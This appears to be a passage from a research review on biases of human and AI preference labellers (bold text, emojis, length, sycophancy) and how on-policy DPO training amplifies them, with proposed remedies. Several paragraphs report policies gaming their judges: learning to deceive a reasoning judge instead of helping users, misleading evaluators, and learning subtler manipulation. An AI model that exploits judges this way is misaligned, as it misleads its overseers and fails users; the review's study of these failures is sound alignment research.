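AI labellers have formatting biases. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed one formatting feature at a time from responses and had preference models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text 89.5% of the time and emojis 86.75% of the time. In the preference datasets the researchers examined, people also preferred bold text, though less strongly than GPT-4, and showed no preference for emojis.

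Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against reward models with a known bias toward bold text and lists. All the pairs came from the policies being trained. Offline DPO sampled about 60,000 pairs at the start, while iterative DPO sampled 20,000 in each of three rounds. The iterative policy used much more of this formatting than the offline policy did with the same number of labels. After one round, it already used about as much as the offline policy did after training on three times as many pairs.

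This suggests that fresh sampling makes a judge's bias worse, but the iterative runs also reset the reference policy every round, which lets a bias build up even if the fresh samples don't contribute to it.

Length is the most familiar case. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that on-policy DPO without a length penalty produced responses about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. The raw win rate kept rising, but the length-corrected win rate fell far below it. Adding a length penalty largely prevented this.

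A policy that labels its own samples can also come to favor longer responses. When Chen and colleagues used a DPO policy's implicit reward as the judge, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length correction, they were 21 characters shorter. Labeling off-policy pairs can also lead to longer answers. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel pairs of responses from two Qwen models, and the policy trained on those labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than a policy trained to prefer the larger model's response in every pair.

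On-policy training can exploit a judge's weakness only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept one kind of wrong answer. One policy produced that kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw, so poor exploration, usually a drawback, was protective here. In another run, exploitation began after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

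### Why many experiments can't detect this

Many comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data, including the PILAF experiments, treat a simulated labeller's scores as the truth. These comparisons can show that a sampling method helps a policy score higher with that labeller, but not that it helps when the labeller is wrong.

In the example with the confident wrong answer, with $\beta = 0.1$, the biased labeller's average score rises from 0.36 to 0.45 over training, while the average oracle reward falls from 0.21 to 0.07. A sampler that reached the biased optimum sooner would misleadingly look like the better method.

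Using a second judge for evaluation, as Sun and colleagues did, is safer but works only if the judges have different biases. Six of the seven preference models that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred bold text, so switching among those six wouldn't expose a policy that overuses it. The seven models disagreed much more about emojis, so a second judge would be more likely to expose a policy that overuses them.

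Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found this problem in a simulated setting. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who wrote the statistical survey.) They used a large model as the "gold-standard" judge to label off-policy responses, and trained smaller judges on those labels. They then trained each policy on its own samples, scored by a smaller judge, without collecting new labels.

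Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring did very well according to the gold-standard judge, so by the usual test the method had avoided reward overoptimisation. But reading the responses showed that the policies had learned to deceive the judge instead of helping the user. The trick also worked on a popular benchmark with a different judge, where a policy with 8 billion parameters outranked much stronger models.

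### What could improve the labels?

Giving labellers more time and expertise is the most direct remedy. Wen and colleagues' runs on true answers show the most this could achieve, since people without time limits established those answers. But people without time limits also made the judgements behind the study's first reward model, and the policy trained with that model still misled evaluators.

Giving labelers more specific instructions may also help. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases there than in datasets based on a single overall preference.

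Labellers can also use AI assistance, such as critiques, generated test cases or debates between models. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. They also tested automatic detection, using a probe of a model's internal activations. The probe spotted flawed code almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write it, but was close to chance on programs from ordinary RLHF.

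Mixing labellers helps if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, if half the labels came from people without the bias, the fitted reward would favour the correct answer by 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer would then make up 21% of responses instead of 76%. None of the multi-round experiments described here replaced the main labeller between rounds, so we don't know how much this would help in practice. Williams and colleagues added a second judge to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

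When developers know which feature labellers overrate, they can correct for it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for formatting and one for everything else, and kept only the output for everything else. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

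Such corrections can carry over to the policy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that PPO with a debiased reward model gave a higher win rate and more concise answers. The size of the effect varies, though. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that two standard length corrections shortened responses by only 1% and 6% in iterative DPO experiments.

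Correcting for an unknown feature is harder. Hahm and colleagues tried two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features in general. Under PPO, the word "AI" appeared in at most 59% of responses with one and 67% with the other, but the policies' win rates reached only 64% and 70%. With a third design, the word reached 100% of responses and the win rate exceeded 90%.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, the equivalent penalty on the confident wrong answer would be 0.2, which would keep that answer at the starting policy's rate of 30%. Reducing it to 2%, the rate accurate labels would give, would take the full 0.5. Applying either penalty requires recognising the wrong answer during training, which the labellers in the example couldn't do.
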